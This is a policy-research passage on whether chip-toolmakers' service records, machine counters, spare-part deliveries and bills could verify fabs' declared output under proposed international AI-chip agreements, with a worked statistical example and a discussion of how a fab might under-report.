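# Toolmakers' Service and Spare-Parts Records as a Check on Chip Factories' Declarations

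## Chip factories, toolmakers and the declarations to be checked

Toolmakers build the machines used in chip factories and usually maintain them after the sale. In doing so, they collect service records on engineers' visits, replacement parts, machine data and bills. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit the production of AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Under such an agreement, a chip factory or the state that hosts it would declare which machines the factory has and how much it makes, and other states would want to check those figures. Because toolmakers' engineers work inside the factories, their service records might contain evidence of whether the figures are true.

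### How a wafer moves through a fab

A fab (short for fabrication plant) is a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon 300 millimetres across in advanced fabs. It builds the chips up in layers, and most layers go through roughly the same cycle. A deposition tool lays a thin film over the wafer. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography scanner projects the layer's pattern onto the resist. Developing the resist removes it from parts of the film, and an etcher cuts away those bare parts, usually with a plasma of reactive gas. The fab then strips off the remaining resist, cleans and measures the wafer, and starts on the next layer.

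An advanced chip has dozens of layers, so each wafer returns to the same types of tool dozens of times. Each trip a wafer makes through one type of tool is a pass. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, estimates that processing a wafer takes over 1,000 steps on more than 50 types of equipment.

A tool is one production machine, such as a scanner or an etcher. Many etching and deposition tools have several chambers, the sealed units where wafers are processed, grouped around a robot that moves the wafers in and out. Two etchers of the same make can have different numbers of chambers, so their capacity can differ by a factor of two or more. An inventory that counts tools but not chambers would not show this difference.

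Fabs usually state their capacity in wafer starts per month, meaning the number of blank wafers that enter production. The number of finished wafers in a month can differ, because a wafer takes around three months to pass through an advanced fab and some fail on the way. A count of finished wafers also does not give the number of working chips. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for at most 88 processors of 800 square millimetres, about the size of a large AI processor. The actual number is lower because rectangular chips do not fill a circular wafer and some of the chips do not work.

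Proposals for controlling chip production focus mostly on the scanner, because it largely determines how fine a pattern the fab can print. The older of the two advanced kinds, the immersion DUV scanner, projects deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through a film of water. The newer kind, the EUV scanner, uses extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres, which no lamp can produce. The latest commercial light sources fire laser pulses at droplets of tin 60,000 times a second, according to *Our business strategy*, an online account by ASML, the Dutch company that builds EUV scanners. A fab without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by printing a single layer in several immersion DUV passes, as the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has done, but this takes longer and yields fewer working chips. Two fabs with similar products may therefore need quite different numbers of passes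 per wafer.

A list of a fab's scanners provides only a fairly loose upper limit on its output. ASML gives 125 wafers an hour as the rate at which customers could start volume production with EUV in 2018. At that rate, one scanner running without a break for a 30-day month would make 90,000 passes. If each wafer needs 20 EUV passes (a number chosen for illustration), that is enough for 4,500 wafer starts a month, or 9,000 if each needs only 10. Scanners can also get faster. The 2018 scanners had a 250-watt light source, and in April 2025 ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt one, though it expects a commercial version to take some time. A more powerful source lets a scanner process more wafers an hour, but an inspector would still count it as one scanner.

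### The toolmakers and their service work

Five companies supply much of the equipment in an advanced fab.

| Toolmaker | Home country | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | EUV and DUV lithography scanners |
| Applied Materials | United States | Deposition, etching, ion implantation and polishing tools |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition and cleaning tools |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Machines that coat and develop photoresist; etching, deposition and cleaning tools |
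| KLA | United States | Inspection and measurement tools |

Supply is most concentrated in lithography. ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements. Immersion DUV scanners have a second supplier, Nikon, and etching and deposition tools have more, including Chinese firms.

All five companies keep earning money from a tool after selling it. A toolmaker's installed base is all of its machines in customers' fabs, and field service is the installation, maintenance and repair that its engineers do there. Fabs pay for this service because idle machines are expensive. When a scanner stops, output can drop across the fab.

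ASML's profile of one of its engineers illustrates how close the contact is between toolmaker and chip factory. He supports EUV scanners in Chandler, Arizona. At seven in the morning he reads a handover report on the customer's problems and what the night team did about them over the last 12 hours. During a breakdown, colleagues work at the machine while he goes through its data remotely, and he asks the customer for extra time on the tool only when he can justify it. He also plans scheduled maintenance and monitors the equipment's health on dashboards. ASML says that local staff resolve about 95% of issues and that its lithography systems stream real-time data from over 100,000 actuators and sensors.

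That is promotional material about one man and perhaps the most complicated machine in any factory. A fab may well do more of the maintenance on simpler tools itself. But for EUV at least, the toolmaker has people on site around the clock who record their work, and it does this for commercial reasons, since no treaty requires it.

### What a fab would declare

No agreement in force appears to require a fab to declare its output for the purpose of limiting AI chips. The most detailed model is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which says that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. Under its Article VI, an international technical body would coordinate the monitoring of AI chip production, from the fabrication of processors and high-bandwidth memory (fast memory placed beside the processor in an AI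 chip) to testing, packaging and assembly. Plants that the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's executive council could cap total annual production and would have to approve by consensus any transfer of machinery for making AI chips, even between member states. The draft is stricter about machinery than about chips because a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can make them for many. It leaves the methods of monitoring to an annex.

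Other proposals fill in some of what a declaration might hold. In the scheme of *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), manufacturers of high-performance AI chips would register their facilities with an international body and report production volumes, technical specifications and sales. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) mentions two rules that inspectors might have to verify at a fab: a maximum number of chips, and a restriction to authorised designs. Put together, a usable fab declaration would probably contain:

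- a list of tools, with model, serial number and number of chambers;
- the location of the fab, and of each tool within it;
- the process generation, meaning the family of manufacturing recipes that the industry sells under names such as "5 nanometre";
- wafer starts for each month, split by process generation;
- finished wafers for each month, ideally with the chip designs on them.

Inspectors could check the top three lines in a single visit, by walking through the fab and comparing serial numbers with the list. The monthly figures are harder to check, because an inspector who arrives in June cannot see February's wafers. The fab's production logs would show them, but those logs belong to the same fab whose declaration is under suspicion.

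The entries in a declaration constrain one another. If a fab declares enough tools for 40,000 wafer starts a month but only 10,000 actual starts, three quarters of its capacity should be idle. This is not in itself a violation, since demand may be weak or the fab may still be starting up, but it implies that the machines are lightly used, and a maintenance engineer sees how worn they are.

### What published proposals say about fabs

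Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the most systematic account of how states might cheat, using nuclear inspections as a model. Under the hypothetical agreement Baker describes, states would report the existence, location, specifications and unique identifiers of their AI chips and of the machines that make them. Baker then considers how a state might produce chips in secret.

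A state might declare its machines honestly but under-report what they produce. To detect this, Baker suggests putting instruments on the machines or their power supply, tracking the fab's purchases of manufacturing materials, and permanently monitoring everything that leaves the site. A state might instead hide extra machines inside a declared fab. For this case, Baker adds inspections for undeclared equipment, checks of the building's layout for secret rooms, and monitoring for incoming machines or machine components. To detect a wholly secret fab, Baker suggests using satellites and other national intelligence, inspecting suspect sites at short notice, and monitoring what fab suppliers sell and to whom.

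Toolmakers come into this scheme as sellers. Their sales would reveal a machine that nobody declared. Baker does not use their later dealings with the customer to estimate how much a declared machine has produced, and leaves that job mostly to the instruments. Instruments would be the better evidence, if fabs let anyone install them. That is a big if, since they would sit inside some of the most closely guarded production lines in the world. (Baker describes all this as a demonstration that verification could work, and explicitly not as a policy recommendation.)

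*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes fab inspections among its ten methods. Inspectors would identify the lithography machines to learn what kind of chips the site can make, and would bound how many it can make using simple measures such as floor area or the number of those machines. They could also take sample chips from the line, perhaps half-finished, to check for required features. Bounding output is a sound idea, but the scanner arithmetic above shows that an inspector who doesn't know the passes per wafer, scanner speed and hours of operation could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Wasil and colleagues identify concealing manufacturing capability as the way to evade such inspections, and note that inspectors need permission from the suspected state.

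*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the broadest treatment of production tracking. Scher and Thiergart consider tracking plausible because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. They list a registry of production sites along the supply chain, documents that follow components from one firm to the next, and physical inspection of fabs. Inspectors would use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to confirm that a fab has the capacity it claims. They rate the feasibility of inspection as high, within a year, and that of tracking raw materials and component parts, including EUV machines, as medium, within one to three years. They leave the details of how production tracking would work to future work.

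*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* comes closest among the newer proposals to using toolmakers' records. Its register of regulated items covers lithography systems, inspection tools, and even the quartz and silicon carbide components of process chambers. Barcodes or radio tags would track the parts, auditors would examine suppliers' documents, and a mismatch between inventories could bring penalties. Some chamber components wear out with use, so such a register would incidentally record part of a fab's consumption of spares. However, the scheme's stated purpose is to stop equipment and parts from reaching illicit producers, and it includes no method for estimating how many wafers a fab has processed from the number of parts it has used.

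None of the fab measures in these works uses toolmakers' service records. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies of eight proposals into categories, but they have no category for maintenance data. Six of the eight proposals track chip production in some form, three include fab inspections and two include caps on production. The idea seems largely unexplored, which could mean that people have overlooked it or that it is not much good.

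A toolmaker's maintenance files would add little if inspectors really did follow every chip from the production line onwards. Koopmanschap and Barten think that chip tracking, transfer controls and the power to halt production at untracked fabs would together be enough for now, because so few plants can make the chips and a covert fab for frontier AI chips is not feasible today. *The Closing Window* (2026) also treats the narrow supply chain as an advantage, since it leaves fewer facilities to monitor.

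But that requires continuous access to the fabs, which states may refuse, delay or withdraw. Even with access, the only evidence about the months before inspectors arrived may be what the fab chooses to show. And if states cannot yet build covert fabs, the likelier form of cheating is a known fab making more chips than it declares, with machines that somebody has to maintain. What could a toolmaker's records add to the fab's own declarations?

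## What toolmakers record when they service a machine

Toolmakers keep service records to repair machines quickly, restock their warehouses and charge their customers. None of these jobs requires knowing a fab's total output, but some require detailed information about how heavily each machine is used. The records therefore vary widely in their value to an inspector. Some show little more than the date of an engineer's visit, while others contain a running count of the wafers a machine has processed.

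### One repair, from alarm to invoice

A stoppage can leave several records before anyone orders a part. Suppose an EUV scanner stops at two in the morning because the stage that carries the wafer has lost its accuracy. The scanner's software writes the time, an error code and the faulty module into its fault log, and sends an alarm to the fab's control system. The toolmaker's on-site engineers, whom ASML calls first-line support, go to the machine. If they cannot find the cause, they call in a colleague who specialises in one part of the scanner. One such specialist, an ASML engineer in Arizona, works on positioning, meaning the parts that hold and move the wafer and the reticle (the plate that carries the chip's pattern). After a remote session on the machine, he shows the customer slides with the problem, the plan and the expected result. By then, the night team has described the fault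 in its handover report.

ASML states on its customer support page that it fulfils over 99% of parts requests within 24 hours and stores spares close to its customers' machines. A part may therefore have crossed the border months before it was needed, in a general delivery to the local warehouse, in which case the customs entry shows neither the machine nor the date of the fault. The warehouse's own record shows which fab it sent the part to and when, and that date is much closer to the fault.

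The engineer then fits the part, tests the scanner and writes a visit report. For a large module, the toolmaker normally records the serial numbers of the old and new parts, because its engineers need to know what the machine contains when it next fails. Small consumables such as seals may appear only as a quantity. If the fab pays for the visit separately, it also has to sign for the work. ASML (2025) states in its annual report that it counts billable labour as delivered only when it receives the customer's sign-off. A signed report is useful evidence because the fab accepted at the time, for reasons unrelated to any treaty, that the work took place.

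Many worn parts go back to the toolmaker for reconditioning. ASML tracks how many of its parts return and how many it can recondition, but the published figure leaves out its repair centres in Wilton (United States), Hwaseong (South Korea) and Beijing, where it wants to improve its data. The omission of Beijing is unfortunate for inspectors, because that centre presumably handles parts from Chinese fabs. ASM, a separate Dutch company that makes deposition tools, replaces components in complete kits that it has already refurbished and tested, according to its *Spares and services*. A record of a kit exchange gives the date of the service but may not show which component had worn out.

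The last document is the invoice, but there may not be one if the machine is new. ASML's standard warranty covers labour and non-consumable parts for 12 months, so the repair in this example could leave a full set of technical records but no invoice.

Toolmakers rarely publish their service forms. The table below therefore relies partly on inference from how the work proceeds, and individual contracts will differ.

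| Record | Who writes it | Who keeps a copy | Place, date and machine | Work done by the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault log | The machine's software | Fab; toolmaker if it downloads the log | Date and machine | Sometimes, if the log includes counters |
| Remote session log | The connection software | Toolmaker, probably also the fab | All three | Only if the engineer downloads counters |
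| Shift handover report | Toolmaker's engineers | Toolmaker | All three | Rarely |
| Visit report | Toolmaker's engineer, sometimes with the fab's signature | Toolmaker and fab | All three | Sometimes, as a counter reading |
| Part order | Engineer or the fab's buyer | Toolmaker and fab | Place and date, often the machine | No |
| Shipment record | Warehouse or carrier | Toolmaker, carrier and fab | Place and date | No |
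| Installation record | Toolmaker's engineer | Toolmaker, often also the fab | All three, with the part's serial number | Sometimes, as a counter reading |
| Return record | Engineer or fab, then the repair centre | Toolmaker | Date, and the machine if the serial number leads back to it | Indirectly, through wear |
| Bill | Toolmaker | Toolmaker and fab | Place and period, sometimes the machine | Only if the price depends on use |

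These records are best at showing which machines a fab has and where they are, and unlike an inspector's visit, they cover the past too. They can also show that a machine has moved, because ASML sells a relocation service and logs the labour hours its engineers spend on each move. But a fab that declares half its real output could show an inspector most of these documents with little risk of being caught, since only a few would contain a count to check the declaration against.

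### What a machine counts

Tools keep counts of their use because use wears out their parts. An etcher usually counts the wafers that pass through each chamber and its plasma hours, the time that the power sustaining the plasma has been on. A scanner counts the wafers it exposes, and its light source counts pulses of light. A machine often has two versions of a counter, one that covers its whole life and one that an engineer resets when fitting a new part.

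Of these records, the wafer counter is the closest to a declared output, although it counts a wafer each time it passes through the machine. Plasma hours are harder to interpret, since one recipe may need the plasma for a minute and another for ten. Pulse counts are comparable only between light sources of the same type. An EUV source that fired 60,000 times a second without a break would reach 30 billion pulses in under six days, while a busy, older type of DUV source took more than half a year.

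Hours alone can mislead too, because a machine may be switched on and ready without making anything. The industry has a standard for sorting them, called E10, from SEMI, the trade association for companies that supply chipmakers. E10 assigns every hour in a period to one of six states:

- productive time, when the machine is processing wafers as intended;
- standby time, when it could work but has no wafers or no operator;
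- engineering time, when the fab or the toolmaker uses it for experiments and tests;
- scheduled downtime, mainly for planned maintenance;
- unscheduled downtime, after a fault;
- non-scheduled time, when the fab does not plan to run it at all, such as a holiday.

Toolmakers watch downtime closely, and they can hardly avoid knowing about it because their own engineers do the maintenance. Bits&Chips' *ASML expects High-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end* reports that ASML is trying to cut both planned downtime and unusually long interruptions on its newest scanners. Availability is the share of time a machine is able to work, whether or not it has wafers to process.

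Downtime is the less useful part of the week for checking output. In a 168-hour week, a scanner might have 110 productive hours, 25 hours of standby, 8 of engineering, 10 of scheduled downtime and 15 of unscheduled downtime. Its owner could halve the declared output by reporting 55 productive hours and 80 of standby. The toolmaker's visit reports would still match the declaration, because the 25 hours of downtime would be unchanged. To find the missing 55 hours, an inspector would need the wafer counter or the machine's own log of its changes of state.

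### When a service falls due

Even without a counter reading, the date of a service can reveal something about a machine's use, but how much depends on the toolmaker's rule for when to service it.

Under calendar-based maintenance, an engineer inspects the machine at set intervals, such as every six months, regardless of how much it has been used. The visit confirms that the machine is still there and that the fab still maintains it, but the interval between visits does not indicate the machine's output.

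Usage-based maintenance is much more informative. In a press release about its argon fluoride lasers, which supply the light for immersion DUV scanners, Cymer, a light-source maker that ASML bought in 2013, gives the old service interval as 30 billion pulses. High-volume fabs reached that total every seven to eight months, an average of about 4 billion pulses a month. A laser that took 15 months would have averaged 2 billion. Someone who knows the pulse interval and the dates of two services can therefore estimate how busy the laser was without seeing its counter.

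Inferring a laser's workload from its service dates can go wrong if the service interval changes. The same press release says that Cymer had developed a new component design that extended the interval to 40 billion pulses, after tests with the Japanese memory maker Toshiba. At 4 billion pulses a month, the next service would come after ten months. An inspector who had not heard about the new design would conclude that the laser's workload had dropped by a quarter, when only a component had changed. ASML also plans maintenance around its customers' production schedules, so a service can presumably come somewhat early or late if the fab has urgent orders.

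In condition-based maintenance, the toolmaker follows the machine's sensor data and replaces a part when its behaviour suggests that it will soon fail, instead of at a fixed interval. ASML uses predictive methods like this to prevent unplanned stoppages. The replacement date then depends on the quality of the individual part and how harshly the fab's recipes treat it, as well as on the number of wafers processed. However, a toolmaker can only work this way if it receives a lot of data from the machine. As fabs move from usage-based to condition-based maintenance, service dates therefore become worse evidence of output, although the machine data the toolmaker holds probably become better evidence.

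### Which bills contain a count

The contract between fab and toolmaker determines what appears on the bill. If the fab buys parts singly, each one appears on an invoice with a date and a price. The invoices don't show how many wafers were made, but an analyst can at least estimate output from a steady series of worn-out parts.

This kind of invoice seems to be rare for ASML's machines. The company's annual report classifies its 2025 revenue by economic activity under EU rules. Spare parts made up 0.2% of the total, or roughly €65 million, while repair, refurbishment and remanufacturing, a category that includes service contracts and extended warranties, made up 14%, or about €4.6 billion. Most of the parts that ASML fits probably never appear as separate sales. Toolmakers whose machines are easier for a fab to maintain itself may well sell a larger share of their parts separately.

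Most ASML service contracts run for a set period at a fixed price and cover full service, only labour, or access to parts, depending on the agreement. ASML spreads the revenue evenly over the term, so neither the invoices nor the accounts would show whether a fab was running at full or half capacity. The workload would still show in the service file, which would list the engineers' visits and the parts they ordered.

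Cymer's OnPulse contract is the clearest case of the opposite arrangement. When Cymer introduced it, the company complained about the "confusing cost of consumables parts transactions", according to a product notice, *OnPulse Support Service* (2007). The contract replaced those transactions with a single charge for parts, labour and remote monitoring. It later covered 900 light sources, according to Laser Focus World's *Cymer's OnPulse LaserLife program covers 900 installed lithography light sources*. Cymer (2015) advertised that its costs "scale directly with wafer production".

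OnPulse still exists, now as part of ASML. The annual report describes a monthly invoice based on the number of pulses counted from each light source. This may be the best invoice in the industry for verification, because it covers a short period, it starts from a count for each machine, and both companies have money at stake in getting the count right. Charging for pulses instead of parts meant that the invoice no longer needed a list of components, which is a loss for anyone studying wear, but it did need a direct measure of use. A pulse count is still not a wafer count, because a laser also fires during tests and calibration, and the number of pulses per wafer varies with the product.

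It is less clear whether ASML charges for EUV service by the wafer. Its annual report mentions service contracts in which part of the payment depends on "the performance of the system". The report does not define this phrase, which could as easily mean hours of availability as wafers exposed. ASML (2024) told investors that it planned a "move to value-based services", which is no more specific.

Some of ASML's service income rises with machine use. Its revenue from service and field options (upgrades to installed machines) grew by 26.2% in 2025, to €8.2 billion, which ASML attributes partly to "higher levels of lithography tool use for certain customers". A fee per EUV wafer could explain this link to use, but so could OnPulse invoices and extra repairs at busy fabs.

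ASM describes its services as outcome-based, but the outcomes it lists are uptime, consistent performance and lower cost of ownership rather than output. If a fab pays for uptime, the toolmaker has to record the hours when the machine was able to work. Those hours include standby, so the bill could be the same for a machine that processed wafers all month and one that was ready but idle.

### What passes through a remote connection

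An inspector who wants the counters as well as the bills would look to remote diagnostics. ASML's connection to its customers' fabs is a good example because ASML has used the same system, secureWISE, since 2005. The American software company PDF Solutions now owns the system. In *Equipment and Fab Integration Solutions*, a set of conference slides from PDF Solutions and ASML, Reback and Gerhardt (2025) state that secureWISE supports all of ASML's equipment and that lithography machines need performance monitoring around the clock.

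ASML's engineers use the connection to download files from the machines, either as needed or through scheduled jobs, some run centrally and others locally. Software monitors performance automatically. An engineer can view the machine's screen remotely and, if an operator approves, take control of it. The system can also send authorised commands to the equipment. Much of this traffic is therefore routine and would occur even in a month without faults.

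The fab could probably shut the connection down or restrict which machines and files ASML can reach, since it presumably controls its own end of the line and ASML's requirements for the system include firewalls and access control. The slides mention the operator's approval only for remote control, not for file downloads, monitoring or viewing. This is rather weak evidence that those functions need no approval, because such brief slides could easily leave out a condition.

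Shutting off the data feed to the toolmaker would be expensive, because specialists would take longer to diagnose faults without the data, and ASML says a stopped machine can cost thousands of euros a minute. It would also be conspicuous, because machines normally send data day and night. A network failure or a new security policy could also cause a gap, but an inspector would at least know which weeks to ask about. Selective blocking is the bigger worry. A fab that kept sending error logs but withheld wafer counts could get most of the benefit of remote support and leave a much less obvious gap.

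The data that does reach toolmakers is too much for anyone to read by hand. Reback and Gerhardt report that machine data has grown threefold in ten years, and ASML (2026) says its systems generate terabytes. The company has begun using AI to search error logs and service records for the causes of faults. ASML reports that in early pilots this identified certain errors over 70% faster than before, and as accurately as engineers. The purpose is faster repair, but it suggests that ASML can search the records of many past repairs together, including engineers' free-text notes. An inspector looking for a pattern across a fab's machines would need to run a similar search.

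ASML knows less about a machine once it stops servicing it. When it reports how many of the systems it has ever sold are still in use, it has to estimate how many of those it no longer services are active, and it puts the share at 33% based on experience. It is unsure whether these machines even run, let alone how many wafers they process.

### The wafer totals that ASML has published

ASML has published some wafer counts, which is the best public evidence that such counts reach a toolmaker. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), ASML's slides for a lithography conference, charts all the wafers exposed on its EUV scanners. The total had reached 124 million by the first quarter of 2023, when ASML had shipped 190 of the systems on the chart. This total must count every pass of a wafer through a scanner, because the industry had made far fewer than 124 million separate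 wafers with EUV.

Other charts in the same slides show that ASML has figures for individual machines as well as a grand total. One gives the number of scanners that exposed over half a million wafers in a calendar year: one in 2020, 15 in 2021 and 51 in 2022. ASML could not have counted those 51 without a yearly figure for each machine. Another chart tracks, week by week from 2018, the most wafers a single scanner had exposed in a day and the highest daily average over a week. The one-day record passed 3,000 wafers in February 2022, and the record weekly average passed 2,900 a day that June. So ASML had daily counts for at least some individual machines. Maas and colleagues do not explain whether the figures came over a remote connection or from the customers, which would matter a great deal if the customer were under suspicion.

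The figures also show that an inspector who worked from a list of scanners and assumed that each ran as fast as the best one would overestimate the fleet's output by a factor of up to three. The scanner that set the daily record was rated at 160 wafers an hour, or 3,840 a day, and reached only about 78% of that on its best day. The average scanner processed far fewer wafers. If the chart's labels run in order of year, the total rose from 59 million to 111 million wafers during 2022, while the number of scanners shipped rose from 127 to 181. That is about 340,000 wafers per scanner over the year, or about 925 a day. The average for working scanners was somewhat higher, because some of those shipped were still awaiting installation.

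More recent totals exist for High-NA EUV, a new generation of scanner with wider-angle optics that can print finer patterns. In its third-quarter results video, ASML (2025) said customers had run more than 300,000 wafers on these machines. Malik's *The Future Of EUV*, an article based on an ASML conference paper, gives a total of 500,000 by December. TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026) reports second-hand that the total had passed 1.35 million by September 2026, with ten systems running at four customers.

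One of those customers is Intel. In a joint announcement the same month, ASML and Intel said that more than one million High-NA wafers had been processed at Intel. Both figures are rounded minimums, so the comparison is rough, but Intel appears to account for around three quarters of the total, with the other three customers sharing the rest. Intel may have supplied its own number, so the announcement does not show that ASML would have known it independently. Still, even a harmless-looking total can easily reveal something about individual companies, which is one reason contracts restrict what a toolmaker may disclose.

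Intel's count of a million wafers also includes wafers used for certifying and testing the machines and for research and development, as well as those for the processors it sells. The scanners counted them all the same way, so an inspector would have to find out how many were meant to become products before comparing such a count with a declaration.

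## Estimating wafer output from parts and service visits

A toolmaker will usually know how many spare parts it delivered for a machine, even without a reading from the machine's wafer counter. Processing wafers wears parts out, so an inspector can try to estimate the number of wafers from the number of parts. The calculation is simple, but its errors are large, and on its own it would probably catch only a fab that cheats quite heavily.

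### From worn parts to wafers

Consider the edge ring (also called a focus ring), which surrounds the wafer in an etch chamber and helps keep the plasma even out to the wafer's rim. The plasma slowly eats the ring away. Let W be the number of wafers the fab makes in a year, and p the number of passes each wafer makes through that type of etcher. The etchers then handle W × p passes. If one ring survives L passes, the fab uses up N = W × p / L rings. Rearranging this gives the estimate:

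W = N × L / p

N is the number of rings that wore out. Fabs keep spares, so N equals the number the toolmaker delivered minus any growth in the fab's stock, or plus any decline.

A toolmaker knows how many parts it has delivered to a fab, but it may not know how many the fab still has in stock. Applied Materials' *Services Master Class* (2022), a set of presentations to investors, explains that parts subscriptions let the company see which parts customers hold and use, while one-off sales do not. In 2021, about 14,500 of Applied's 42,500 tools had a subscription of some kind. So for at least two thirds of the tools, an inspector would probably have to ask the fab about its stock. A fab hiding some of its output could claim that rings it had used were still in the storeroom. An inspector can count the rings there, but the count shows only the stock on the day of the visit.

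L is also awkward because engineers often measure wear in plasma hours. *Chamber Cleaning*, a guide from the toolmaker Plasma-Therm, does this for cleaning schedules. A ring that lasts 400 plasma hours will last 8,000 passes at three minutes each, but only 6,000 at four.

### How long real parts last

Published lifetimes for edge rings are rough. TheElec, a Korean electronics news site, reports that fabs replace silicon rings every 10 to 12 days and tougher silicon carbide ones every 15 to 20. If we assume a chamber handles 400 wafers a day, a silicon carbide ring lasts 6,000 to 8,000 wafer passes. Precise Ceramic, which sells such rings, advertises them with an illustrative cost comparison that uses 50,000 wafers per silicon carbide ring. The gap between these figures is a reason not to take L from a seller's marketing material.

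The figure of 400 wafers a day could also be badly wrong. In a press release that TechPowerUp republished, Lam said that memory makers had produced five million wafers with its cryogenic etching process, which entered volume production in 2019. Nearly 1,000 chambers were using the process at the time of the release. That averages about 5,000 wafers per chamber, less than two weeks' work at 400 a day. The average may be low partly because many of the chambers were new or because a wafer needs several passes, but cutting very deep holes is presumably also much slower than ordinary etching.

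Polishing pad lifetimes are measured in wafers, which makes them easier to compare. Fabs flatten a wafer between layers by pressing it against a rotating pad. In *Technological breakthrough in pad life improvement and its impact on CMP CoC* (1999), a case study, pads lasted 100 to 400 wafers, with an average of 250, and better grooves and settings more than doubled the average. In *Reduced Cost of Ownership Oxide CMP Process using 300mm Consumables*, Brannon and Carter rejected one candidate pad at a Texas Instruments fab because its performance dropped after about 400 wafers. Tseng, Mohan and colleagues (2016), in *A Microreplicated Pad for Tungsten Chemical-Mechanical Planarization*, describe a pad that can last up to 2,000 passes of gentle final polishing. Pad lifetimes therefore differ by a factor of 20, and many pads come from materials companies such as 3M, so the toolmaker's deliveries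 may not include them.

Ion sources have the widest range of lifetimes. An ion implanter fires charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties, and the ion source is the small chamber where the machine produces them. *Modifications to improve lifetime of the ELS ion source* (Rathmeli, Hsieh and Trueira, 2000) reports a typical lifetime of 100 to 300 hours for one family of machines, and over 1,300 hours with a new cathode, the heated electrode inside the source.

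Platow, Bassom and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Cathode Ion Source for Axcelis' High Energy Implanters*, show how quickly L can change. They work for Axcelis, which makes implanters, and tested sources on multiply charged arsenic, one of the most destructive jobs an implanter does. The standard cathode lasted only 20 to 30 hours because its thin side walls wore through. A stepped shape that protected the walls raised its life to about 100 hours. The engineers then added a second cathode and switched between the two. They expected the source to last 200 hours, but it ran for over 400. They attribute the extra life to tungsten knocked off the working cathode, about half of which landed on the idle one and rebuilt it. Inspectors should prefer observed lifetimes to calculated ones, since even a part's own designers can underestimate its life by a factor of two.

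Even an observed lifetime may not apply to the machine next door. In Semiconductor Digest's *In situ chemical cleaning for improved ion implanter utilization* (2008), engineers from the chipmaker Atmel and its supplier ATMI give an average source life of 250 hours, plus or minus 90, for one implanter. They also say that the fab's implanters of that class averaged 3.3 source changes per machine per month. Multiplying the two gives 825 hours of running time in a month, which has only about 730 hours. Sources on the other machines must have had shorter lives, perhaps because they ran different chemicals. (The 250-hour figure comes from a mix without boron trifluoride.)

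The spread of 90 hours amounts to 36% for a single source, but it matters less over many sources because long and short lives partly cancel out. If the lives vary independently, the average over the roughly 40 sources that one machine used in a year would be uncertain by about 6%, and the average over 1,200 parts with the same spread by about 1%. Using the wrong average, as in the 825-hour month, is a more serious error because counting more parts does not reduce it.

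### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. A fab declares 240,000 wafers for the year. Each wafer makes 40 passes through a certain type of etcher, and an edge ring lasts 8,000 passes. The fab should therefore have used 240,000 × 40 / 8,000 = 1,200 rings.

The toolmaker's records show that it shipped 1,500 parts. The fab added 60 of them to its stock and used the other 1,440, which implies an output of 1,440 × 8,000 / 40 = 288,000 wafers. That is 48,000, or 20%, more than the fab declared.

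The fab used 240 more rings than expected, but errors in the inspector's figures could explain the excess. Suppose the figures for L and p are each uncertain by 10%, and the stock figure adds another 3%. If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(10² + 10² + 3²), or about 14.5%. The expected number of rings is then 1,200 ± 174, so the excess is 1.4 standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one honest fab in 12 would show an excess at least this large. Nearly 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips, so an inspector who treated 1.4 standard deviations as proof could expect to accuse an honest one in most years.

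Inspectors could do better by repeating the calculation for other parts. The table assumes that each part has the same errors and the same 20% excess as the ring.

| Evidence | Combined error | Excess in standard deviations | Honest fabs with an excess this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of part | 14.5% | 1.4 | 1 in 12 |
| Four types, all errors independent | 7.2% | 2.8 | 1 in 350 |
| Four types, same error in p | 11.3% | 1.8 | 1 in 26 |
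| Any number of types, same error in p | At least 10% | At most 2.0 | 1 in 44 at best |

The third row is more realistic than the second. If all four parts wear out in the same type of etcher, they share one value of p. Even parts from different tools can share the error, because the inspector may have worked out every pass count from one description of the fab's recipe. If the real recipe has 10% more layers than the inspector thinks, the wafer estimates from all four parts will be too high.

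Adding a fifth or sixth part would therefore help very little. Reducing the error in p would help much more. Halving it to 5% would raise the result for four parts from 1.8 standard deviations to 2.8, as much as making all the errors independent would. But that requires someone to see much of the recipe, which is among a chipmaker's most valuable secrets.

A cautious inspector might want a discrepancy of three standard deviations before making an accusation. With a single type of part, the fab would have to exceed its declaration by about 43% to reach that threshold, so it could declare 240,000 wafers and make 340,000 without reaching it.

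The assumed 10% errors are also optimistic, given the lifetimes above. Inspectors could most plausibly get errors that low by calibrating the estimate at the fab itself. They would count wafers and worn-out rings for a few months and divide the number of wafers by the number of rings. In the example they would find 200 wafers per ring, and they would not need to know L or p, only whether the ratio later changed. A fab that planned to cheat could spoil the calibration by replacing its rings early while the inspectors were there. If it replaced them after 6,667 passes instead of 8,000, the inspectors would find 167 wafers per ring, and the 1,440 rings it used later would match its declaration of 240,000 wafers almost exactly. The fab would use some extra rings and lose some production time, which may be worth it to hide 48,000 wafers.

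### Why the number of parts per wafer changes

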